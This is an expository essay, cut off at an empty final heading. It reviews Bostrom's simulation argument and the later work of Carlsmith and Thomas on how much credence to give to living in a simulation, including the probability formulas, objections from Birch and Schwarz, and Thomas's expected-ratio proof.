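# Carlsmith and Thomas on the simulation argument

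## Bostrom's argument and the credence it leaves open

The simulation argument concerns how likely it is that we live in a computer simulation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2003 in the *Philosophical Quarterly* paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* It deals with simulations whose inhabitants are conscious. A "sim" is a person living in such a simulation, and a "non-sim" is a person living in the ground level of reality, which no computer runs. Bostrom's conclusion is weaker than its reputation suggests, because he argued only that at least one of three things is true, one of which is that we are sims.

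That leaves open how much credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability) we should give to being sims, and two Oxford philosophers have since taken up the question. In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith rebuilt the argument so that it no longer depends on claims about future computers. His chapter on it is a complete rewrite of an essay he posted on his blog earlier that year. Teruji Thomas, of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, released *Simulation Expectation* as a working paper in 2021, revised it in May 2022 and May 2023, and published it in the journal *Erkenntnis* in December 2024. Unlike Bostrom's argument, as Thomas points out, his own is an argument that we are sims. It starts from a premise about the expected ratio of sims to non-sims. Carlsmith calls Thomas's treatment the most rigorous in the literature and took much of his terminology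 from the 2021 version.

The question matters in practice to effective altruists, who try to work out from evidence and careful reasoning how to do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is the key moral priority of our time. As Carlsmith lays it out, the usual case for longtermism is that we live very early in the history of a civilisation that may one day fill the accessible universe, so our choices could affect an astronomical number of later lives. If we are sims, that picture is less likely to be true of us. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, raises the possibility that simulators could end a simulated civilisation soon after it begins to use too much computing power. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, adds that small or brief simulations probably take fewer resources than large ones,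 so a sim has good reason to doubt there will be a tomorrow. Still, Bostrom thinks that, to a first approximation, sims should do what non-sims should do.

### The three alternatives

Bostrom starts from two assumptions. The first is that a sim can be conscious, which he bases on "substrate independence", the thesis that a mind like ours could run on silicon as well as on nerve tissue. The second is that a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of conscious sims with a trivial part of its resources. Carlsmith collects Bostrom's estimates for this second assumption: 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for one human brain, 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the whole of human history so far, and 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a planet. Even at the highest estimate, such a computer could simulate the mental history of humankind in about a millionth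 of a second.

The estimates are this low because Bostrom lets the simulators model only as much of the world as they need to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. The simulators can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and model distant stars only roughly. If somebody does notice an anomaly, they can edit that person's brain.

Given the two assumptions, Bostrom argues that at least one of the following holds:

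1. Almost no civilisations at our stage reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations devote more than a negligible part of their resources to "ancestor simulations", which are simulations of their own earlier history.
3. Almost all people with experiences of our general kind are sims.

The second alternative requires almost all mature civilisations to lose interest, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, describes as a strong convergence.

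The reasoning behind the list is a short calculation. Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity, f_I the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs. Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilisation before maturity. Each civilisation then contributes, on average, H non-sims and f_p × f_I × N × H sims. H cancels, and the fraction of people who are sims comes out as

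f_sim = f_p f_I N / (f_p f_I N + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in ten reaches maturity, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested one runs a million. Then f_p f_I N = 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, and f_sim = 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. With N still at a million, the share of sims would fall to one half only if f_p × f_I were one in a million, so at least one of the two fractions would have to be one in a thousand or lower. Bostrom's estimates of computing power allow N to be far larger than a million, in which case f_p × f_I would have to be proportionally smaller for the share to be one half.

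*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reported and repaired a flaw in the formula, which assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people before maturity as civilisations that don't. In Carlsmith's example, one civilisation has 10 people and later runs 1,000 simulations of them, while another has a billion people and runs none. The formula puts the share of people who are sims at 500/501, but the true share is about 1 in 100,000. The argument works again if we assume that the two kinds of population don't differ by an astronomical factor (a factor of a million is harmless), or if we count only people at our own point in history, such as those born a given number of years from the first one-megahertz processor.

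### From a share of people to a credence

Nothing so far concerns what any particular person should believe about themselves. For that Bostrom needs a further step, which he calls the "bland indifference principle". If we knew that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences were sims, and had no information to suggest that our own experiences were more or less likely than other people's to be simulated, our credence in being sims should be x. In symbols:

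Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom supports the principle with an analogy from genetics. Suppose 60% of people carry a certain stretch of junk DNA with no observable effect. A person who knows this and nothing else relevant should be 60% confident of carrying it. He thinks being a sim is like carrying the sequence.

A common objection is that we might be early, with all the simulations still to come. Bostrom grants this possibility, but neither sims nor non-sims can tell which generation they belong to, and if they all guessed that they came first, almost all of them would be wrong.

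Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, spells out the minimum credence in being a sim that follows from the principle and the three alternatives. If the first two alternatives are false, the third is true, and given the third we should be almost certain that we are sims. So one's credence in being a sim must be at least about 1 minus one's credence that either of the first two holds. Somebody who puts 0.7 on the first two together has to put roughly 0.3 on being a sim. The argument doesn't determine how to divide one's credence between the alternatives.

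Bostrom suggested in 2003 that we spread our credence about evenly over the three alternatives. In a 2008 version of his FAQ, he tentatively put the probability that we are sims at around 20%. In the 2025 version he gives only a "substantial probability", and he now tends not to give a number, partly because it would suggest false precision. He also observes there that many people find it obvious which alternative is true but disagree about which. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers said the chance that we live in a simulation is at least 25% or so. Schwitzgebel, who quotes that figure, gives 0.1% to 1%.

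Those last two differ by a factor of at least 25, and the argument does not settle which is more reasonable. Anyone who accepts all of it and still stops at 1% must be about 99% sure that civilisations like ours almost never mature or almost never simulate their past. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in *Analysis*, tries to justify that confidence by arguing from self-preservation that mature civilisations almost never simulate their past. A civilisation that creates conscious sims should expect some of them to create sims in turn, until the stack of simulations overloads the computers at the bottom or somebody lower down switches it off. A civilisation that cannot rule out being in the stack therefore has a strong motive not to create sims. The strength of this argument depends on nearly every mature civilisation being that prudent, because a few reckless ones with planet-sized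 computers could produce a great many sims.

### What a sim could know about computers

The estimates of computing power come from our physics, which we learned by observing our world. If we are sims, that world is simulated, and the computers that matter are outside it. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Carlsmith quotes, says we "know essentially nothing" about the resources there. So the more the argument persuades us that we are sims, the less reason we seem to have to accept its premise about computing power.

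Carlsmith calculates how sharp the conflict is. Suppose someone is 99% sure of Bostrom's claims about computing power and gives the remaining 1% entirely to being a sim in a world where those claims are false. Suppose also that, if the claims are true, they put a third on being a sim, as an even split over the alternatives suggests. Their credence is then 0.33 that they are a sim and the claims are true, and 0.01 that they are a sim and the claims are false. Conditional on being a sim, they must therefore be 33/34 sure, or about 97%, that computers at the ground level are as powerful as Bostrom supposes, which is a lot of confidence about a place they have never observed. To bring that confidence below one half, they would have to reduce the one-third credence to less than 1/99, far below anything Bostrom has in mind.

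Birch shows that a sim cannot use the computers it seems to observe to set a lower limit on the power of the real machine. The real machine must be able to do whatever the computers it simulates can do, but the simulators need not build working virtual supercomputers to convince us that such machines are possible. They need only give one observer the experience of reading about them. A sim can therefore safely infer only that somebody, somewhere, could run at least one simulation.

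Bostrom answers by considering two cases. If we are in a simulation, then the underlying reality permits simulations, contains at least one, and the third alternative is true. If we are not, our evidence about computing power is sound and the argument proceeds as before. This works as long as the third alternative is "we are sims". It does not establish that *most* people are sims, since the first case requires only one simulation with us in it, even if running it took an enormous amount of computing power. So the reply leaves Bostrom with four possibilities instead of three: we are sims, or one of the original three alternatives holds. The dispute between Birch and his critics became whether that longer list still sets a lower bound on anyone's credence.

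### Trusting some of the evidence

Birch's main complaint is that Bostrom is sceptical only where it suits his argument. Bostrom needs good evidence about the physical limits of computation to get the three alternatives. To get the indifference principle, he needs us to have no evidence about anything that would distinguish a sim from a non-sim, such as whether we have physically real hands. These two requirements conflict if our evidence about our hands is at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers, as it seems to be.

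The shortcuts make the difficulty worse. The simulations Bostrom describes save computing power by faking the stars, so anyone who knew that the stars they see are real would have strong evidence that they are not a sim. Carlsmith remarks that, by ordinary standards, we have better grounds for our beliefs about the stars than for our beliefs about the processing speed of a computer nobody has built. Bostrom cannot easily dismiss this as a general doubt about the external world, because he presents his argument as starting from the assumption that things are the way we believe they are.

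Birch argues that if Bostrom stops claiming good evidence about computing and falls back on the four possibilities, he needs a new principle: given only that *if I am not a sim, a fraction x of people are sims*, my credence in being a sim should be at least x. Birch doubts this principle and changes the DNA case to show why. Suppose people hear that 60% carry the sequence, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. A carrier may have heard a false figure, so it is no longer clear that 60% should constrain anyone's credence.

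In a discussion of Birch's paper on the forum LessWrong, a commenter called Benja replied that the new principle follows from the old one, which Birch was willing to grant for someone with no other relevant evidence. The italicised conditional can be true in two ways. Either the fraction is x, in which case my credence in being a sim should be x, or the fraction is something else and I am a sim, in which case my credence should be 1. My overall credence should be a weighted average of x and 1, so it should be at least x. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, made a similar point less formally. He argued that if we assume we are not sims, our evidence about computing is good and Bostrom's original reasoning applies.

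Birch conceded in the thread that he had formulated the principle wrongly, but he kept his objection. In Benja's first case, my evidence about the fraction is accurate, and a non-sim is much more likely to have accurate evidence. Birch argued that once the description of the case includes this, my credence in being a sim could reasonably fall below x.

Benja was not persuaded, and has the stronger argument. Birch's paper contains a valid derivation of Bostrom's constraint from the four possibilities and the principle as first printed, so printing a different principle afterwards does not invalidate it. There is also a shorter, more direct argument. If the first two alternatives are false and I am a non-sim, then I am a non-sim in a world where almost everyone like me is a sim, and the bland indifference principle leaves almost no credence for that. Birch therefore has to reject the indifference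 principle itself, on the ground that our evidence favours our being non-sims even when most people are sims. He says in the thread that this is his considered view.

For this to succeed, he would need to point to something that we observe and hardly any sim would. Benja compares this to a gene that turns its carriers' hair black. A red-haired person who learns that 60% of people have the gene should not be 60% confident of having it. Particle accelerators might provide similar evidence, if those inside a simulation that used little computing power failed to behave as quantum mechanics predicts. Benja proposed restricting f_sim to people in worlds where physics looks much as it does to us. Indifference is hard to dispute within that group, and doubts about simulated accelerators become doubts about how many sims the group contains.

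## Carlsmith on choosing the observers to compare ourselves with

Benja's proposal narrows the group within which we count sims and non-sims. Carlsmith calls such a group an "observer class", and his first requirement is that you know you belong to it. Bostrom counted people with human-type experiences. He could have counted people whose experiences exactly match ours, or every creature that seems to itself to live early in its civilisation's history, and the share of sims might be very different in each class. Carlsmith uses invented cases, most of which first appeared in his blog essay, to find out which classes the argument can use.

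### Finding yourself on the map

The essay starts with what Carlsmith calls a Type 1 argument. In an argument of this type, we accept our ordinary picture of the world, including the prospect that our descendants will run a great many simulations, and infer that we are probably sims ourselves. Carlsmith compares the picture to a map that shows a few non-sims and a huge number of sims. If we can't tell from what we observe where on the map we are, we are probably among the sims.

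This reasoning clearly works in one case. You wake up in a white room with the number 3 on your hand. You read a sign whose author claims to have made nine sims and one non-sim, put them all in white rooms with identical signs, and given each a number between 1 and 10 drawn from a hat. If you believe the sign, your credence in being a sim should be about 90%. The 3 makes no difference, because a sim was as likely to get it as a non-sim. Carlsmith needs only the weaker claim that it would be silly to feel sure you're the non-sim, and he doesn't insist on exactly 90%.

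Suppose the sign also says that the nine sims are squid-people with tentacle arms and the non-sim is human. You look down and see human hands. Your credence that you're a sim should now be about 0%, although sims still outnumber non-sims nine to one.

Carlsmith thinks our situation is closer to this second case. He imagines a finite universe in which humans are the only intelligent species and are on course to run enormous numbers of simulations. A stable world government, however, has passed a law that every sim must be a squid-person. Some of these squid-people will seem to themselves to live early in the history of a squid civilisation that will later run its own simulations. Most creatures who seem to live early in history are then sims, but the humans can see that they are not squid-people.

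He then makes the sims more like us. The government might allow human sims, but only at a visibly lower resolution than our experience, or only if they are much more attractive and happy than any of us. Or it might allow everything and run ancestor simulations as accurately as it can, but with so many details lost to history that no sim ever sees the exact set of books on Carlsmith's shelves. That last version is very close to Bostrom's. But when Carlsmith draws a map of it, he starts with what he can see, a man called Joe in a room with certain books. He puts the simulations in Joe's future and notes that nobody in them sees those books, so he can still find himself on the map, as Joe.

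This map puts the books on a non-sim's shelf, so they can't be treated like the number 3 in the white room, a detail that sims and non-sims were equally likely to get. The sign there didn't identify who had drawn the 3. Carlsmith concludes that Type 1 arguments fail unless the map contains other people with exactly our observations.

### The button and the light speckles

Carlsmith agrees that pointing at a bookshelf is a bad way to prove that one isn't a sim. He illustrates this with a scientist who has built a scanner that can copy a person's body and brain. She stands in a white room within the scanner's range, about to press a red button. According to the sign on it, the button will create nine sims with experiences exactly like hers, each facing what looks like the same button. If she is a sim, pressing it will create nobody. If the original scientist presses the button, ten people will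 have the experiences she is having, nine of them sims, so it seems natural for her to be about 90% confident that she is a sim.

In the next version, the scanner has a small defect: it can't copy the random speckles of light in her visual field, so each sim sees a different pattern. She could now pick out one speckle, observe that on her map only the non-sim sees it, and conclude that she is the non-sim. Carlsmith finds this absurd. Suppose that on her way to the button she finds a note from a graduate student who has repaired the scanner so that it copies the speckles too. It would be very odd if reading the note took her from being sure she isn't a sim to being fairly sure she is one.

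In the cases with the speckles, the books and the squids' tentacles, only non-sims share a particular feature of our experience. Carlsmith therefore expects the same answer in all these cases. If the scientist should worry about the exact copies, she should also worry about the copies with different speckles, and the rest of us should worry about ancestor simulations whatever books are on our shelves.

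One can also refuse to worry about the exact copies. Suppose the sims will run on laptops in the office next door, and the scientist reasons that she isn't one of them because she is in this room and not in that office. Carlsmith calls this "indexical dogmatism". In *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects similarly to arguments that begin from simulations our descendants will run: "But I know that I'm not in the future!" Carlsmith compares the dogmatist to someone who reads a sign saying that there are nine sims and one non-sim with identical observations, and that the reader is the non-sim. Anyone who believes the whole sign must conclude that they are the non-sim, but nine of the ten people who read it and reach that conclusion are wrong.

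Pressing the button might show the scientist whether she is a sim. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* points out that running a simulation successfully is some evidence of not being in one, because an attempt inside a simulation can also fail for lack of computing power at a lower level. If the sign is right, a scientist who could confirm that her nine sims existed would know that she was not a sim, but she has no such evidence before she presses the button.

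### Fixing the odds before looking

The squid story can make a human suspect that she is a sim only if she believes one part of it, that there are a great many sims, and rejects another, that they are all squids. Birch accused Bostrom of the same selective scepticism. Carlsmith makes the difficulty worse with a sign that also says that what it tells sims about the number of sims is false. A reader who suspects that she is a sim can then no longer rely on the sign for the number.

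His repair is the Type 2 argument, whose formulation he credits largely to his friend Katja Grace. In it, you consider which other worlds you should have taken just as seriously before you observed anything, rather than where you are in a world you already believe in. He tells it as a story about a soul waiting to be born and its guardian angel, Bertha. Bertha describes a world with one unsimulated version of the twenty-first century and one realistic simulation of it, each with the same number of people. She then shows the soul a photograph of Carlsmith's bookshelf and asks whether the shelf is more likely to turn up in the unsimulated version than in the simulated one. Nothing about the books suggests either version, so the soul answers that the shelf is equally likely to turn up in both.

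The soul is born as Joe, forgets the conversation, and hears on the news that the government will run one ancestor simulation that does not include his bookshelf. He draws a map that places him at the ground level and gives it 70% credence. Bertha reappears and draws a second map, with Joe and his shelf inside the simulation and an unsimulated Earth in its past. Joe's observations occur exactly once on each map, and he had agreed beforehand that the two were equally likely. Nothing he has seen since favours either, so he cannot give 70% to the first and ignore the second.

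With nine simulations, Bertha draws nine alternative maps, one for each simulation that could contain Joe. These nine and the map with Joe at the ground level started out equally likely, and all ten fit what he sees, so the ground-level map can have at most 10% of his credence. If he gives it 5%, he must give at least 9 × 5% = 45% to being a sim, and if he gives it 1%, at least 9%.

Carlsmith compares this to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates one person in a red jacket and nine in blue; if it lands tails, one in blue and nine in red. If you find yourself in a red jacket, your credence in heads should be 10%. Ten people exist either way, so the answer does not depend on the disputed question of whether your existence is evidence for a larger population.

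### The three conditions in the thesis

Carlsmith distinguishes the two types of argument differently in the essay and the thesis. In the essay, a Type 1 argument tries to show that you are lost on a map you already accept, and a Type 2 argument makes you consider other maps. In the thesis, an argument is Type 1 if it assumes that Bostrom's claims about computing power are very likely, and Type 2 if it doesn't rely on them. So an argument that takes those claims for granted and then follows Bertha's reasoning is Type 2 by the essay's test but Type 1 by the thesis's. Carlsmith also criticizes Type 1 arguments less strongly in the thesis. He allows that the objections to them may have answers, and recommends Type 2 arguments because they don't depend on those answers.

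The thesis replaces Bertha with three conditions on an observer class. Here O is your membership of the class, E is all your evidence, and f_sim is the fraction of the class who are sims.

1. Membership: your evidence includes the fact that you belong to the class.
2. Observer-class indifference: if you knew only that you belonged to the class and what fraction of it were sims, you should set your credence by Bostrom's indifference principle. In symbols, Cr(SIM | O, f_sim = x) = x.
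3. Admissibility: the rest of your evidence does not change that credence. In symbols, Cr(SIM | E, f_sim = x) = Cr(SIM | O, f_sim = x).

If almost everyone in the class is a sim, then by the second condition, someone who knew only this and that they belonged to the class should be almost certain of being a sim. By the third, you should be just as certain given all your evidence. So for any class that meets the conditions, you should give at most a trivial credence to being a non-sim in a world where almost everyone in the class is a sim. Carlsmith calls this the Core constraint.

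For example, suppose the class contains 999,999 sims for every non-sim. Then at most a millionth of your credence in that ratio can go to your being a non-sim. If your credence in the ratio is 0.2, your credence that the ratio holds and you are a non-sim can be at most 0.2/1,000,000, or one in five million.

The Core constraint applies to every class that meets the conditions, so nobody has to defend one class as the correct one. But some classes make it trivial. People with experiences exactly like yours meet all three conditions, but you have no particular reason to think that many such people exist, since even a very detailed ancestor simulation would get something wrong. To challenge what we ordinarily believe, the class has to be wide enough that a large majority of its members being sims is a serious possibility. Carlsmith's main example is "early-seeming people", humans who have the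 experience of living in the early history of their civilisation, before technological maturity.

Carlsmith expects little disagreement about the first two conditions for this class, so the argument depends on Admissibility. Admissibility holds if, given that you are an early-seeming person and given the fraction of such people who are sims, the rest of your evidence is equally likely whether or not you are a sim. By Bayes' rule, such evidence doesn't change the odds that you are a sim.

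Carlsmith supports this with a more elaborate version of the bookshelf case. A government announces that it will run exactly a billion ancestor simulations, with different books on the shelves, and then switch them off before they reach maturity. Every simulated government makes the same kind of announcement to its citizens. This world has one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones, and people on all of them hear that they are not sims. Before you look, your experiences are no more likely to occur on the unsimulated planet than on any of the others. So the announcement cannot give you good reason to think you live on the one planet where it is true.

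This shows that your *experiences* don't favour being a non-sim. To reach Admissibility, Carlsmith also needs your *evidence* not to favour it. Some philosophers would object that a person who sees a real star has better evidence than a sim with the same visual experience. Birch's considered view, that our evidence favours our being non-sims even when most people are sims, could rest on a similar claim. Bostrom and Chalmers reply that learning that most people like us are sims would undermine such evidence. In Carlsmith's analogy, someone who learned that aliens had put most human brains into vats overnight should stop trusting the impression that their own brain is still in their skull.

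But Thomas pointed out that we may not have learned that most people like us are sims, and may only give it some credence. Carlsmith answers that most of whatever credence we give it should go to our being sims, and that our theory of evidence should allow for this. Someone who thinks that seeing real stars is better evidence will not accept that without further argument. His best support is the case of the scientist at the button. He says that even if she thought there was only a 10% chance that the button would be pressed, she could not comfortably be almost 100% sure of being a non-sim. He admits that he has no worked-out theory of evidence that gives this result.

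### Why "all the sims are squids" is no defence

If the repair works, it also works when the planned simulations are of squids. We can compare ourselves with the wider class of early-seeming *creatures*, including those in worlds where one kind of animal simulates a billion planets of a second kind, whose governments wrongly announce that they will go on to simulate a third. Humans are no more likely, in advance, to be the first kind than the second. So a human who hears her government promise a billion simulated squid civilisations, and no other simulations, cannot be confident that the promise is true. Although she obviously isn't a squid, she might be a human simulated by lions in a world where nobody ever simulates squids.

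Many people think this goes too far, and Carlsmith has some sympathy with them. He suspects that Bostrom's argument would have persuaded fewer people if it had begun with squids, and he would like to find a principled difference between the squids and the ancestor simulations. He suggests that the squid case seems weaker because it fits a much more abstract description. We can be fairly sure that one set of books is as likely as another to end up in a simulation, but less sure that humans are as likely as squids to end up in one.

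A difference of that kind may not help much, because you can still be very likely to be a sim even if Admissibility fails badly. Suppose the ratio alone makes the odds a billion to one that you are a sim, and you think a life as dull as yours is a million times more likely for a non-sim. The odds are still a thousand to one that you are a sim. Carlsmith is uneasy about how much the conclusion depends on these very large numbers.

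Carlsmith is less sure what to make of a case in which your government plans to put a small tag reading "you are a sim" in every sim's visual field. You have no tag, so if you are a sim, somebody must have simulated you without one while leading you to expect that your own civilisation would tag its sims. That differs from the arrangement your government describes, and it is hard to say how likely each arrangement was in advance. The absence of untagged sims from the government's story doesn't rule them out, because whether that story is true is what is in question.

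### Which worlds are alike?

Carlsmith describes the Type 2 argument as a demand for comparable credence in "structurally similar" worlds that contain your observations. This distinguishes it from general scepticism, because a world that consists of nothing but your mind has a very different structure from an ordinary one, and so the argument gives you no reason to take that world seriously. But whether two worlds have similar structures depends on how we describe them. If we describe the tagged squids loosely enough, as one animal simulating another that has some beliefs about its situation, then worlds with and without tags count as similar, but almost any other world would too.

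Carlsmith illustrates the danger with the box factory paradox, which he quotes from the philosopher Alan Hájek. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want to know the probability that a cube has a side of half a foot or less. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But those same cubes have faces of up to a quarter of a square foot, out of a possible one square foot, so if we treat all areas as equally likely, the answer is 1/4. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, it is 1/8. These answers contradict one another, even though each treats the possibilities evenly under some description.

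The simulation argument has the same problem if the government plans to simulate only people who are happier than we are. Under a Type 2 argument, we should consider that we might be the happier sims of some even more miserable people. How likely that is depends on how happy people tend to be across all possible worlds, which we cannot learn by appealing to similar structure.

Bostrom claimed in 2003 that his indifference principle avoids these paradoxes because it concerns only which observer you are. Carlsmith answers that this protection is most secure when you have settled which world you are in and are unsure only which observer in it you are. Unless the sims have exactly our experiences, the argument has to compare different worlds, so it needs a view of how likely each world was to begin with. Carlsmith accepts this in the essay, saying that structural similarity only helps us form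 reasonable priors. The argument is therefore about as secure as our judgement that two things could have swapped places, which is very secure for light speckles and much less so for humans and squids.

One commenter on the essay objected to arguing about priors at all, because our priors are whatever we had before any observation and so reading an essay cannot change them. But an argument can show someone that the odds they have been using are unreasonable without telling them anything new about the world. The commenter also said that enough evidence brings people with different priors into agreement, but it does so only when the hypotheses predict different observations. Bertha's maps all predict the same ones, so Joe's starting odds will not change however long he looks.

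Schwarz agrees that priors decide the matter, but his differ from Bertha's. Some possible worlds are exactly like ours until today and turn into plum jam tomorrow. Nothing we have seen rules them out, yet we rightly give them negligible credence, so their prior probability must be very low. He thinks scenarios in which we are sims also have a very low prior probability. In such scenarios, either our experience of tables and trees is deceptive or, if simulated trees count as real trees, there is a hidden layer of reality that we have no need to suppose. He concludes that we should reject indifference between sims and non-sims even when both live in the same world.

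Schwarz's appeal to hidden layers may make worlds with simulations less likely than worlds without them, which Carlsmith can accept. But in a world with one unsimulated Earth and nine simulated ones, the extra layer exists whichever Earth is ours, so it gives us no reason to think ours is the unsimulated one. Schwarz also argues that most programs capable of producing a subject would give it poor and chaotic experiences, so our coherent ones are evidence against being sims. That matters less if we compare ourselves only with early-seeming people, since the sims among them have coherent experiences too.

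His remaining reason, that rationality requires us to give negligible credence to being radically deceived, does apply within a single world. He concedes that this begs the question against someone who believes we are in a simulation, but he sees no need to argue from premises a sceptic would accept. However, if the scientist at the button followed this rule, she would be almost certain that she is not a sim, while expecting nine exact copies of herself to be just as certain and wrong.

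## Thomas on getting odds from an expected ratio

The Core constraint limits how much credence you can give to being a non-sim in a world where High ratio is true, meaning that sims greatly outnumber non-sims. It doesn't limit how likely you can think such a world is. If you give High ratio a credence of only 1%, you can obey the constraint and still be about 99% sure that you are a non-sim. Thomas wants to show that we are much more likely to be sims than non-sims, so he replaces High ratio with a different premise.

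### Replacing High ratio

Thomas drops High ratio partly because we don't have much evidence for it. He reckons that Bostrom gave it a credence of about a third, which is compatible with a two-thirds credence in being a non-sim. It is also hard to imagine what would be good evidence for it. Suppose you discovered that the people in your world will create far more sims than there are people in your world. This straightforwardly supports High ratio only if your world is the ground level, but an argument from High ratio concludes that it probably isn't.

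The new premise, High expectation, is that if I am a non-sim, the expected ratio of sims to non-sims in my observer class is high. It differs from High ratio in three ways.

First, it is conditional on our being non-sims. If we are, our physics describes the ground level, and we can use what we know about computers and human motives to estimate how many sims there will be.

Second, it concerns the expected ratio, the average of the possible ratios weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that, if we are non-sims, our descendants have a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a million sims for every non-sim, and otherwise create none. The actual ratio is then almost certainly zero, but the expected ratio is 1,000.

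Third, it covers only people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth, a narrower class than Carlsmith's early-seeming people. Thomas is willing to change this definition if another class makes the premises more convincing.

He doesn't defend High expectation in detail, but he thinks Bostrom's estimates of computing power support it much better than they support High ratio. If our descendants could easily run enormous numbers of simulations, "even on a whim", a small probability that they will do so is enough for High expectation. But if the ratio would be a million to one, that probability has to be well above one in a million.

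### From a ratio to odds

As before, SIM is the claim that you are a sim and O is your membership of the observer class. Let NON be the claim that you are a non-sim. Thomas works with odds, which are one probability divided by another:

Odds(SIM : NON | O) = Pr(SIM | O) / Pr(NON | O)

Pr here measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, not how confident anyone is. The odds compare only sims with non-sims, and leave out the possibility that you are neither, such as a Boltzmann brain (a brain formed by a chance fluctuation of matter).

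Suppose one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer. If you know this, and know nothing about yourself except that you smoke, your probability of developing it is 1/15 and the odds are 1/14, because there are fourteen smokers who escape it for every one who doesn't. Thomas calls the general principle Calibration. If you know only that you belong to the class and that it contains r sims for every non-sim, the odds that you are a sim are r:

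Odds(SIM : NON | O, ratio = r) = r

This is Bostrom's indifference principle stated in terms of odds, and it needs a similar restriction on how we describe the properties. For example, only one person in eight billion is me, but I can be certain that I am me.

Calibration applies when you know the ratio. Thomas proves that it has a consequence for people who don't:

Odds(SIM : NON | O) ≥ Exp(ratio | O, NON)

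The right-hand side is the expected ratio given that you are a non-sim, so the odds that you are a sim are at least that high.

He illustrates the proof with an example. Suppose that, if you are a non-sim, there is a 90% chance that the class contains no sims and a 10% chance that it contains 100 for every non-sim. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Call the world with no sims A and the world with 100 sims per non-sim B. If being a non-sim in B gets one unit of probability, being a non-sim in A gets nine, because it is nine times as likely. By Calibration, being a sim in B gets 100 units. The totals are 100 units for being a sim and 10 for being a non-sim, so the odds that you are a sim are at least 10 to 1.

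If those are all the possibilities, you should be about 91% confident that you are a sim, and about 92% confident that you live in the world with 100 sims per non-sim. That world was only 10% likely if you are a non-sim. Carlsmith objects to holding that 10% fixed once you accept the Core constraint.

The odds are "at least" 10 to 1 because the class might contain sims but no non-sims. For example, if lions simulate humans and no unsimulated humans ever exist, everyone on anything like 21st-century Earth is a sim. This possibility cannot affect the expected ratio, which is calculated on the assumption that you are a non-sim in the class, but it can add to the probability that you are a sim.

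The general proof uses the same reasoning for every possible ratio:

1. The probability that you are a sim is at least the sum, over all values of r, of the probability that you are a sim and the ratio is r. Worlds with no non-sims in the class can make it larger.
2. By Calibration, each term in that sum is r times the probability that you are a non-sim and the ratio is r.
3. The probability that you are a non-sim and the ratio is r equals Pr(ratio = r | O, NON) × Pr(NON | O).
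4. Adding up r × Pr(ratio = r | O, NON) over all values of r gives the expected ratio. So Pr(SIM | O) is at least the expected ratio times Pr(NON | O).
5. Dividing both sides by Pr(NON | O) gives the result.

The proof assumes that the class has finitely many members. In an infinite universe there may be infinitely many sims and infinitely many non-sims, and the ratio between them is then undefined. Bostrom, who thinks our universe may well be infinite, proposes using densities. We would take the share of observations made by sims within a sphere around some starting point and find the value this share approaches as the sphere grows. If we are sims, the starting point would be the ground-level computer that runs us. Thomas does not try to fix the problem this way, and notes that all reasoning from frequencies has serious problems in infinite populations.

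### What the rest of your evidence may do

We know much more about ourselves than that we live on a version of 21st-century Earth. As before, E is all your evidence. Thomas calls a class admissible if it satisfies two conditions:

1. Odds(SIM : NON | E) = Odds(SIM : NON | O)
2. Exp(ratio | E, NON) = Exp(ratio | O, NON)

The first condition is that the rest of your evidence doesn't change the odds that you are a sim. The second is that it doesn't change the ratio you would expect if you were a non-sim. Together they allow us to replace O with E on both sides of the earlier result:

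Odds(SIM : NON | E) ≥ Exp(ratio | E, NON)

If High expectation is true, the right-hand side is high, and so are the odds that you are a sim.

Carlsmith's version of admissibility has to hold separately for each possible share of sims. In the 2021 version of his paper, Thomas proved his result both from a condition of that sort and from the pair of conditions above. He preferred the pair because it is easier to see how far those conditions can fail. If the rest of your evidence multiplies the odds by α and the expected ratio by β, the odds are still at least α/β times the expected ratio. For example, if the expected ratio is a million, and something about your life divides the odds by a thousand without affecting the expected ratio, the odds that you are a sim are still at least 1,000 to 1.

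The class can include general facts about your world, such as its laws of physics, the limits of its computers and the apparent course of its civilisation. Thomas thinks the details he leaves out, like your name and address, hardly matter. Even a very dull life is only weak evidence that you are a non-sim, because simulators who want to watch a few interesting people may simulate everybody else too.

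However, Weatherson (2003), in *Are You a Sim?*, uses an invented property to show that the rest of your evidence can't be irrelevant to every property. Suppose 90% of people are sims, and you spent last night in a way that almost nobody else ever has. Call someone a "suman" if they are a non-sim who had such a night or a sim who didn't. Since hardly anyone had such a night, about 90% of people are sumans. But you had such a night, so you are a suman only if you are a non-sim. You therefore can't be 90% confident that you are a sim and also 90% confident that you are a suman, so how you spent the night must be relevant to at least one of these properties.

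The natural reply is that a night like yours is as likely to happen to a sim as to a non-sim. If so, having such a night leaves the odds that you are a sim unchanged and counts heavily against your being a suman. Weatherson objects that having no reason to think such a night more likely for one than for the other is different from having a reason to think it equally likely for both. That is true, but Carlsmith's case of one unsimulated planet and a billion simulated ones provides a reason to think the likelihoods equal, at least for experiences.

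### A vast and mostly lifeless universe

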